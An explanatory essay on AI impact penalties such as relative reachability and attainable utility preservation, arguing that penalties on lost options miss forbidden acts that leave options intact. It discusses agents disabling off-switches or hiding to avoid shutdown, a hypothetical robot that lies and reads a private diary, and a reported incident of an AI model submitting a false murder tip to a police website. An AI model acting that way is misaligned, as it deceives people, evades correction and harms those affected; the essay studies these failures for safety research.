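# Forbidden actions that leave options intact and permitted actions that destroy them

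## Two ways to judge an action: options lost and rules broken

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. AI safety researchers study these penalties because designers tend to describe the task but leave out most of what the agent should avoid while doing it. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room rarely thinks to mention the vase in its path. The unknown objective is the correct goal, including every prohibition the designers failed to write down.

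An agent that does not know its whole objective can be careful in different ways. Under the low-impact framing, it avoids option loss, which is a reduction in the states it can still reach or the goals it can still achieve after an action. Under the not-forbidden framing, it avoids whatever may be prohibited, where a prohibition is a rule against taking an action, regardless of the state the action leaves behind. Impact penalties are appealing partly because people hope that an agent that keeps options open will also avoid violating prohibitions nobody wrote down, but whether it does depends on what the penalties measure.

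### States, actions and values

Most of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, which consists of a set of states (the possible descriptions of the world), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so history matters only to the extent that the designers include it in the state.

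The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now gets multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth about 0.35 today. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

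$Q$ therefore includes both the action's immediate reward and the later reward it makes possible. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the $Q$ of the best action there. Both depend on the reward function, so the same action in the same state has a different $Q$ for an agent rewarded for clean floors than for one rewarded for bread.

### Penalties on lost options

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) made an early proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted an alternative to adding safety clauses to an AI's goal, because the list of clauses has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. Their AI maximises $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the goal, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They measured impact against a world in which nobody had switched the AI on. One version describes the world by millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka,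 and compares their probabilities with the AI on and off. They also put an upper bound on $u$, so that a huge gain on the task could not outweigh a huge impact.

Later proposals kept the shape. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write it as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers specified, $b_t$ is the baseline, $d$ is the deviation of the actual state from the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The baseline is what would have happened by default, usually if the agent had done nothing.

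"By default" is hard to define. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines in gridworlds, small test environments laid out on a grid. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. In a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, such an agent took the dish off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. The inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, avoids this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

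*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Under this baseline, the agent gains nothing by returning the vase to the belt. Some damage occurs only later, so the comparison also requires simulating the steps that follow. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always safe, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash.

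The remaining choice is the deviation measure. Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues proposed, starts from $R(x;y)$, which expresses how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. If the best route takes $N$ steps, $R(x;y)$ is the expected value of $\gamma_r^{N}$, with $\gamma_r$ a discount factor for reachability. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. With $s'_t$ for the baseline state and $|S|$ for the number of states, the deviation is

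$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

This penalizes the agent for states that are harder to reach than under the baseline, and does not reward it for states that are easier to reach. If $\gamma_r = 1$ and chance plays no role, every $R$ is 0 or 1, and the formula gives the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached under the baseline and now cannot. Averaging over states makes the penalty depend on how many states are lost. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so it penalizes one broken vase as much as a hundred.

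Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the proposal of Turner and colleagues, counts goals where relative reachability counts states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, other goals the agent could have had, and each one has its own value function $Q_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing,

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

To get the agent's final reward, AUP divides this penalty by a scale, $\text{SCALE}(s)$, multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward.

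AUP penalizes any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue the auxiliary rewards. If those rewards are positive, $\text{SCALE}(s)$ can be $\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, the total the agent could still attain after doing nothing for one step. Dividing by this total keeps the penalty from growing when someone expresses the auxiliary rewards in larger units. In one case from the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every $Q_i$ to zero. The unscaled penalty then equalled the scale, so the agent's net reward was $1 - \lambda$, and with $\lambda$ above 1 it never went to the goal.

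Turner and colleagues penalize increases in what an agent can achieve, as well as decreases, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can do more for almost any goal by hiding in the factory than by doing nothing, and a penalty on decreases alone would let it hide without penalty. Penalizing increases also means penalizing an agent for becoming more able to do the right thing, even though nobody minds that change.

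Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt this formula in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the sum of absolute differences from a conservative default action, but replace the $Q$-values with scores from several overseers. They also adjust $\lambda$ during operation, because AUP provides no principled way to choose it and no guaranteed limit on how often the agent does something unwanted.

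Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the agent's next task will be task $i$, $V_i^*(s)$ is how well it could do that task starting from $s$, and $\beta$ is a weight. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. The future-task reward gives the agent more reward when it is well placed to do whatever comes next, so it gets less when it closes off tasks. In the paper, every possible goal state has the same probability.

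On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take food away from a person who is about to eat it, since some future task might involve the food. The fix is to imagine a second agent that follows the baseline during the current task, and to give the real agent the bonus for a future task only once both agents have reached its goal. In a world without chance, if the goal is $n$ steps from the actual state and $n'$ steps from the baseline state, the bonus is $\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$. The relative reachability penalty is $\max(0, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n})$, which equals $\gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'})$. Since the agent can't affect $\gamma^{n'}$, the bonus and the penalty give it identical incentives.

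Relative reachability and the future-task reward depend only on the state an action leads to. AUP's definition lets an auxiliary reward depend on the action too, though Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random from functions of the state alone. Lindner and colleagues mention that the state can always be extended to include the last action. Unless the auxiliary rewards depend on the action or the state includes it, two actions that lead to the same state get the same score.

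### Constraints on the act itself

A constraint can tell such acts apart. In a constrained Markov decision process, each action in each state has a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside its reward, and the agent must keep the expected discounted total of these costs within a limit $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter kind of constraint, which requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le d$ at every step. To forbid lying, a designer sets the limit $d$ to 0, the cost of everything other than a lie to 0, and the cost of a lie to 1, whatever state the lie leads to.

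Designers who know a constraint can write it in. If they cannot put it into a formula, the agent may be able to learn it from the behaviour of experts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for doing this. In its running example, an agent plans the shortest path across a grid, finds that the expert goes around a certain region, marks that region as off limits and plans again, until its path matches the expert's. Some constraints remain that nobody wrote down and no demonstration revealed. These belong to the unknown objective, and they are why Turner and colleagues declined to assume that designers can specify everything relevant.

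Penalties and constraints are closely related mathematically. A common way to solve a constrained problem is to maximise $r - \lambda c$ and raise $\lambda$ until the agent stays within the limit, so $\lambda$ sets how heavily a violation counts against the reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest reading the $\lambda$ of an impact penalty the same way, as the weight on an implied constraint. But that constraint limits deviation from the baseline, and raising $\lambda$ makes every penalty larger without changing which acts are penalised.

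A penalty and a ban can have different effects as rewards grow. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies a small simulated world in which a network should bring people water even when its own task earns more reward. A fixed penalty can suffice if the network's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough, whereas a veto on the action works however large the reward becomes. For side effects in general, Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however much someone wanted one, because breaking an egg is irreversible.

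So a penalty and a constraint can differ in how strict they are and in what they are about. The second difference is the main reason that having low impact and obeying unwritten rules may not coincide, as a very small example can show.

### The household robot

Suppose a robot works in a house that its designers describe by two facts. The flour stock is a whole number from 0 to 10 and can only fall, because the robot bakes but does not shop. The vase is either intact or broken, and the robot cannot mend it. This gives 22 states (11 × 2). Nothing changes unless the robot acts, so the inaction baseline is the same as the starting state, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the state just before the robot's latest action.

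The designers specified only a reward for baking the bread that the householder orders. Nobody passed on the householder's rules, which forbid the robot to smash the vase, tell lies or read the diary in the bedside drawer. The robot is able to break all three. It can say that the oven is off when it is on, or read the diary and put it back exactly where it was. Neither of these acts affects the flour or the vase, so the state is the same afterwards as before.

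Sorting acts by the householder's rules and by the robot's options, counted over the 22 states, gives four cells:

| | Options kept | Options lost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Reading the diary and putting it back | Smashing the vase |
| Permitted | Dusting the shelf | Baking the ordered bread |

The rows and columns need separate information. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes the same point about software agents, where permission to use a tool does not determine whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The columns also depend on who does the undoing and how the designers describe the state. For example, the householder could buy more flour, which the robot cannot do. The robot can restore all 22 state facts after reading the diary, even though nobody can undo the reading.

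Smashing the vase is wrong and dusting the shelf is acceptable under both framings, so these examples don't help us choose between them. If the test worlds contained only fragile vases and harmless chores, keeping options open would look the same as obeying the rules. To tell the two framings apart, we need the diary and bread examples, which come out differently under each.

The diary matters because a failure there is hard to notice. If reading it removes no options, a penalty on lost options will be zero, and the robot will read private papers while appearing cautious by its own measure. The problem with the bread is visible, because the robot hesitates over the one job it was given. Lowering $\lambda$ until the robot bakes the bread would fix that, but $\lambda$ also multiplies the penalty for the vase, so the robot would be penalized less for smashing it.

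One act in either cell refutes the claim that the two framings always agree, but weaker claims can still be true. For example, keeping options open might make forbidden acts rarer overall. A more detailed description of the house might also move opening the diary into another cell, because a state that recorded who had read the diary would change when the robot opened it.

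## The case that keeping options open guards against unknown prohibitions

The researchers who proposed impact penalties mostly defended one of these weaker claims. They start from the fact that designers usually get more than one try. Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a repeated game. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent works out the best behaviour for it and acts, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one for the next round. The agent should keep its regret low over the whole game, where regret is the gap between what it achieves and the most it could have achieved, both measured by the correct reward function.

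Some mistakes in a game like this do much more harm than others. A factory robot with a faulty reward may go to the wrong place, which wastes one round. If it breaks an expensive machine, the designers can still fix the reward, but the machine stays broken and the correct goal is harder to achieve in every later round. So while the agent has a faulty reward, it should stay able to pursue the correct one.

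An agent can't aim directly at staying able to pursue the correct goal, because nobody has told it what that goal is. Turner and colleagues answer that damage rarely affects only one goal. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and breaking a machine prevents it from making many kinds of widget. The correct goal is probably among those affected, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the correct one too. They think everyday life works this way. For example, someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, although hiking has little to do with flying.

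The designers must also still be able to make the correction, so AUP penalizes an agent for avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting the weight $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how wrong their reward might be.

### Side effects as lost future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone made a mistake. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They model this as two tasks in a row, with nobody resetting the environment in between. The agent knows only the first task. If it breaks a vase during that task, it can't put flowers in the vase during the second.

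This approach only requires designers to give each possible future task a probability, which is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues define each task as reaching a single state, and expect such simple goals to cover more complicated ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

Krakovna and colleagues say they aim to capture the heuristic "do no harm" in terms of the options available in the environment. This works when the harm would interfere with something the agent might later have to do. The householder's rule about the diary is harder to capture this way, because it restricts the robot but never becomes one of its tasks. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could learn the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, which would include more of what people care about, but still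 in the form of tasks.

### Three readings of the equivalence

The claim that a low-impact agent also avoids forbidden acts could mean several things. Let $F$ be the set of acts forbidden under the unknown objective, and $H$ the set of high-impact acts, meaning those with a penalty above some threshold.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $H = F$: the high-impact acts are exactly the forbidden ones | A forbidden act with low impact, or a permitted act with high impact |
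| Coverage | $F \subseteq H$: every forbidden act has high impact | A forbidden act with low impact |
| Insurance | Preserving options keeps total loss low until the designers correct the goal | Large losses before the correction, or no correction |

Baking the ordered bread refutes the identity claim but not the coverage claim, which allows some permitted acts to have high impact. Reading the diary refutes both. Neither example settles whether the insurance claim holds, because that claim is about how much the losses add up to. One secret reading of a diary adds to the sum but doesn't show how large it is.

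The wording of the original papers fits insurance best. Turner and colleagues write that avoiding impactful actions "to the extent possible" will "greatly increase the chance" of preserving the agent's ability to pursue the correct reward. They add that preserving options for arbitrary goals can "often" preserve them for the correct one. These claims are about probability, whereas identity and coverage allow no exceptions. Krakovna and colleagues write that their bonus "tends to" penalize side effects. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls it a "hope" that an agent able to pursue random goals will also remain able to pursue the correct one.

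Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) come closest to stating the insurance reading outright in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They can accept a robot that wastes time pacing the factory floor, but not one that destroys value for the true task. If the agent avoids that destruction, the designers can correct any error and "eventually achieve low regret".

The same paper also suggests that with a general solution to side effects, designers could specify what the agent should do without listing what it should not. They could rely on this for unwritten rules only if the solution covered nearly all of them. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers one possible definition of a negative side effect, as something that reduces the value the agent could attain under the true reward. An agent that preserves this value avoids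 all negative side effects by definition, but it could still break any prohibition whose violation doesn't reduce that value.

### How the insurance works

The simplest case is an agent that can always get back to where it started. In the SafeLife paper, named after the test environment it uses, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping the starting state reachable limits how much value the agent can lose for the true reward. A short calculation shows why. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent can return from its present state $s$ to the start $s_0$ in $k$ steps. It could go back and then act as well as possible, so

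$$V(s) \ge \gamma^k V(s_0), \qquad V(s_0) - V(s) \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.996$, any goal is worth at most 250. If the way back takes five steps, the agent loses less than 5, or about 2% of that maximum. This limit holds for every reward function, so the agent doesn't need to know which one is correct.

This is a strong argument for reversible actions, but it has two gaps. Turner and colleagues point out that many tasks make it impossible to return to the start. The limit also applies only to what the agent can achieve from now on, so going back doesn't cancel the loss from anything it did wrong before.

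Turner and colleagues include both kinds of loss in their 2022 paper on formalizing side effects. They study a game in which a human knows the true reward and the agent has only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At a random time, the human reveals the true reward, and the agent pursues it from then on. Before that time, the best strategy trades off the reward the agent expects to collect while it waits against how well it will be able to pursue the true reward later.

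If the human has the same probability $p$ of revealing the reward at every step, the agent should act as if its reward were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V_R(s)]$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Both expectations run over the possible true rewards. The first term is the reward that state $s$ brings on average, and the second is the average value the agent could attain from $s$ if it learned the true reward there.

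Suppose the household robot thinks the householder is equally likely to value the vase at 1 per step or not to care about it. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$. An intact vase is worth an expected 0.5 per step, or a discounted total of 5 if it stays intact forever. Breaking it therefore lowers $R'$ by $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.95$ at every later step. The robot has good reason to walk around the vase even though nobody has mentioned it.

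The value of keeping options open depends on when the correction comes. If $p$ is close to 0, the second term almost vanishes, and the agent does best by maximizing the average of the rewards it considers possible. If the human reveals the true reward at the start, there is no waiting period during which the agent would need to keep options open.

The theorem makes two assumptions that matter for unwritten prohibitions. First, it assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, so the human could not reveal a rule against lying unless the state included a record of lies. Second, it assumes that the timing of the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. But in the original repeated game, designers correct the mistakes they see. If nobody notices the robot reading the diary, the correction may never come, and the loss grows each time the robot reads it.

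Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that maximizes its own options may prevent people from correcting it. They did not derive AUP, or any other existing penalty, as the solution to their game, and they call the choice of baseline, and the choice between penalizing losses and penalizing all changes, "more of an art than a science". The theorem therefore supports the general idea of preserving options better than it supports any particular formula.

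### Random goals in five small worlds

The first AUP experiments asked whether arbitrary goals could really stand in for the correct one. Turner and colleagues built the tests from five gridworlds, in which the agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It had to

- reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of (Options);
- reach a goal without bumping into a person walking back and forth (Damage);
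- leave its own off-switch alone, even though shutdown would stop it reaching the goal (Correction);
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards (Offset);
- reach a goal without stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

The agent earned 1 for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed this penalty. Completing the task with the side effect therefore scored −1, worse than doing nothing. Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so none contained information about crates or people. The agent learned over 6,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

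An agent without a penalty took the most direct route to the goal and failed the Options, Damage and Correction tests. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the world passed every test except Correction, because disabling the switch has a delayed effect that a one-step comparison mostly misses. A version that looked nine steps ahead passed all five. Relative reachability failed Correction and Offset, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized increases.

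In the learned version, five auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the values of different goals rise and fall together. If they didn't, the designers would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

A rough calculation shows why so few might do. Suppose an act cuts the agent off from a fraction $f$ of all states, and the agent's value for a goal depends mainly on the best state it can reach and stay in. A random reward then has its best state among the lost ones with probability $f$, and the chance that $n$ independent random rewards all miss the loss is

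$$(1-f)^n$$

If the act cuts off half the states, there is about a 3% chance that none of five random rewards will detect it. If it cuts off no states, no number of random rewards will detect it. Random rewards are good at detecting lost options, whether or not anyone forbade the act that removed them.

The experiment couldn't separate option loss from wrongdoing, because the forbidden behaviour always left a lasting change in the grid. The clearest case is Damage, which represents injury to a worker. When the agent bumps into the person, the person disappears from the grid and every state that includes them becomes unreachable, so the harm is an option loss by construction. A world where the agent could insult the person, who then walked on as before, would have tested whether keeping options open also guards against forbidden acts that leave options intact.

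### Scoring the agent on goals it never saw

Turner and colleagues later ran a more demanding test on Options and Damage, scoring AUP by their formal criterion. They let an agent act for 10 steps, then revealed a new goal and calculated how well it could do from there. The score included what the agent had earned under the new goal during the first 10 steps. They repeated this for 1,000 random goals and compared AUP with an agent without the penalty.

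In Options, AUP scored higher for 780 of the 1,000 goals, with a median advantage of 10.27. In Damage, it scored higher for only 493, and the median difference was −0.03. The mean difference there was 1.22 in AUP's favor because AUP occasionally scored much higher. Turner and colleagues did not know why the two worlds differed.

The designers' intended goal gives 1 for being at the target and −2 for the side effect. On this goal, AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. These numbers are large because the penalty applies at every step, and with $\gamma = 0.996$, losing 2 per step forever adds up to 500. On the exact opposite goal, AUP was behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage, so it had kept most of its ability to pursue either goal.

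The Damage results fit poorly with the argument from arbitrary goals. Keeping the person on the grid was very valuable under the intended goal but had almost no value under a typical random one. The agent still avoided the collision, but the link between arbitrary goals and the correct goal looks much weaker than in Options.

### Tasks that need irreversible acts

Some of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments used tasks that the agent can't complete without making some states unreachable, which the AUP tests mostly lacked. In their Box world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Even the longer route makes the starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. In the Soko-coin worlds, boxes stand in the agent's way as it collects coins, which disappear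 when it picks them up.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward with a simpler bonus for being able to return to the start. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt restaurant, the unwanted act is taking the customer's dish. In the other worlds it is breaking the vase or leaving a box stuck.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
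|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for returning to the start is all or nothing. Once the task makes a return impossible, the bonus no longer affects the agent, which takes the shortest route. The future-task reward lets the agent collect the coins but still gives it a reason to keep the boxes movable.

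This is good evidence that a penalty on lost options can allow necessary losses, such as when the household robot uses flour to make bread. But the result depended on tuning. For each agent, the researchers tried eight weights for the bonus and chose the largest that still let the agent earn full reward on its task, or at least 90% of full reward for the neural network versions. They could do that because they knew what success looked like in each world.

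Sushi is the only one of these worlds in which a person could lose something. The baseline protects the meal only because the customer would have eaten it by default. The agent has no information about whose dish it is. If the dish had been sitting on a table, the baseline would not have protected the customer's claim to it in this way.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have so few states that a computer can calculate every value exactly. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through this world building or removing patterns, and a small disturbance can spread far. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in such environments.

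Turner and colleagues got AUP to work there a year later. Random rewards over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen it to reflect anything people care about.

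The measure of side effects was how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The task reward ignored green cells. On the four tasks, AUP's side effects were about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of those of an otherwise similar agent without the penalty. AUP matched or exceeded that agent's reward on three tasks and fell short on the fourth. The 39% result came from the only task with randomly appearing cells, where AUP also earned 11% more reward than the other agent.

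A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, reduced side effects more than AUP on two of the mostly static tasks. However, the agent earned less reward with it on both tasks, and usually earned none on the task with randomly appearing cells. The cruder penalty restricted the agent, whereas AUP let it move crates and put them back with little penalty.

Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward was enough because destroying patterns lowers the value of a wide range of goals. That fits the original argument, but some of their results fit it less well. To their surprise, AUP performed worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards. A random reward without the trained network reduced side effects by 48% on one of the four tasks, but little or not at all on the other three. Part of AUP's success may therefore depend on how easily an agent can learn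 a particular auxiliary reward.

The test also assumed that the true reward was about the existing green patterns, so a low side-effect score preserves that reward's value "by construction", in the paper's words. SafeLife therefore shows that AUP can protect fragile things nobody mentioned, in a world far too large to list them. It has no equivalent of the diary, because an agent gets a perfect score if it leaves every green pattern as it would have been.

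### More recent work

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small agents trained from scratch. Researchers have since applied the idea in other settings. Overman and Bayati adapted AUP to a panel of overseers. They still present the original method as a safeguard for designers who may have specified the wrong reward, and describe its effect as "conservative, reversible behavior".

AUP preserves what a single agent can do later. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of AI agents, focuses instead on how to preserve a supervisor's ability to intervene as agents come to depend on one another. This is similar to the requirement in the repeated game that designers remain able to make corrections. The agenda proposes comparing several ways of governing the same growing system, including one that optimizes only for performance and one that reassesses control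 periodically.

The agenda also includes a search by theorists for cases where "prohibited effects and required service cannot be separated", starting with models small enough for researchers to list every dependency. Its extreme baseline is total shutdown, which satisfies any limit on risk but fails any requirement to provide a service.

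## Why a forbidden act that can be undone escapes the penalty

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a false tip about a murder to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that lists unsolved homicides. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and the site was one of those pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form on the site, saying it might have information about one of the cases.

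The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four categories of misbehavior, and describes the cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The police still objected, in a statement that mentioned victims and grieving families and told technology companies to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

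Anthropic and the police can both be right, because an entry in a spam list takes almost no options away from anyone, and giving the police false information about a murder is still wrong. The tip wasn't a test of AUP or any similar penalty, but it belongs in the same cell as the household robot's diary reading, among forbidden acts that leave options intact. It left them intact partly by luck. If someone had forwarded the tip, detectives might have lost hours on it. A penalty calculated in advance would include that risk, weighted by its probability, but nothing for the falsehood itself.

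### Where the terms cancel

A forbidden act that can be undone escapes the penalty because $Q$ is defined as the reward the agent gets now plus the discounted value of the state it reaches next.

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_i(s'_a)\right]$$

Here $s'_a$ is the next state after action $a$. AUP compares this with the same quantity for doing nothing, so the difference also has two parts:

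$$Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) = \big[R_i(s,a) - R_i(s,\varnothing)\big] + \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V_i(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_i(s'_\varnothing)]\big)$$

The auxiliary rewards in the AUP gridworlds did not depend on the action, so $R_i(s,a)$ and $R_i(s,\varnothing)$ were equal and the square bracket was zero. If the action also leads to the same next state as doing nothing, the second part is zero too. The penalty is then zero for any number of auxiliary rewards and any value of $\lambda$.

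Suppose the household robot has $\gamma = 0.9$ and a single auxiliary reward, which is 0.6 in the present state and 0.4 in the same state with the vase broken. Suppose also that using up flour never leads to a higher reward. The robot then does best on this reward by staying where it is, which is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. With the vase broken, the best it can do is worth 4.

| Act | Reward now | Discounted value afterwards | $Q$ | Difference from doing nothing |
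|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Saying the oven is off when it is on | 0.6 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Smashing the vase | 0.6 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The scale here is 6. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for smashing the vase subtracts $0.67 \times 1.8/6$, or about 0.2, from the robot's task reward, and the penalty for the lie is zero.

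When the penalty for lying is zero, whether the robot lies depends only on the reward the designers wrote. Suppose that reward includes 0.01 for ending conversations quickly, and the householder asks fewer questions when she hears that the oven is off. The robot will then lie every time she asks, and raising $\lambda$ won't change that, because $\lambda$ multiplies zero.

A more detailed description of the house helps only a little if the robot can quickly undo what it did. Suppose the designers add to the state whether the diary is in its drawer. Taking the diary out now leads to a different state, so the penalty is no longer exactly zero. But the robot can move between the two states in a single step. If the auxiliary rewards are never negative, its value for any goal in one state is at least $\gamma$ times its value in the other. With Turner and colleagues' default of $\gamma = 0.996$,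 each step can therefore change the total by only about 0.4% of the scale. The total penalty for taking the diary out and putting it back is at most about 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for completing a task.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the same limit would be about 0.15, which might be enough to stop the robot. But Turner and colleagues found that low values of $\gamma$ led to large penalties for ordinary movement in their gridworlds, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. A robot that can walk around freely needs a $\gamma$ close to 1, which also keeps the penalty small for taking out a diary and putting it back. The designers want a small penalty when the object is a crate, but the formula gives the same result for a diary.

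### Five hundred lies

The missing penalty would matter less if the designers cared only about what happens after they correct the goal. But regret in Turner and colleagues' repeated game covers every round, including those before the correction. Leaving discounting aside, if the correction comes at step $T$, the total loss is

$$\sum_{t<T} \ell_t \;+\; \big[V^*(\bar{s}_T) - V^*(s_T)\big]$$

where $\ell_t$ is what the agent loses at step $t$ by the correct goal, and $V^*$ is the value it can attain under that goal from step $T$ on. The state $s_T$ is the one the agent is actually in, and $\bar{s}_T$ is the one it would be in if it had done no damage. The sum is the loss before the correction, and the bracket is the loss after it. Keeping options open limits the bracket.

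Suppose the correct goal subtracts 1 for each lie, and the robot tells 500 lies before the householder explains that she minds. The lies have not affected the flour or the vase, and the robot can still reach every state it could have reached without lying. From then on, it can do as well by the correct goal as if it had never lied, so the bracket is 0. The sum is 500, because the robot has already lost 1 for each lie.

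Discounting doesn't fix this problem with the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.996$, 500 lies in consecutive steps add up to a loss of about 216. If the householder valued the vase at 1 per step and the robot broke it on the first day, she would lose 250. The two losses are similar under the correct goal, but AUP gives the robot a reason to avoid only breaking the vase.

Turner's essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which proposed an early version of AUP, set a modest target for impact measures. He hoped that even an agent with the wrong goal would "do small (bad) things instead of big (bad) things". One lie about an oven is a small bad thing. This version also adds up the penalties for all the actions in a plan, which gives the agent a kind of impact budget. But each lie has a penalty of zero, so the robot can tell 500 of them without using any of the budget.

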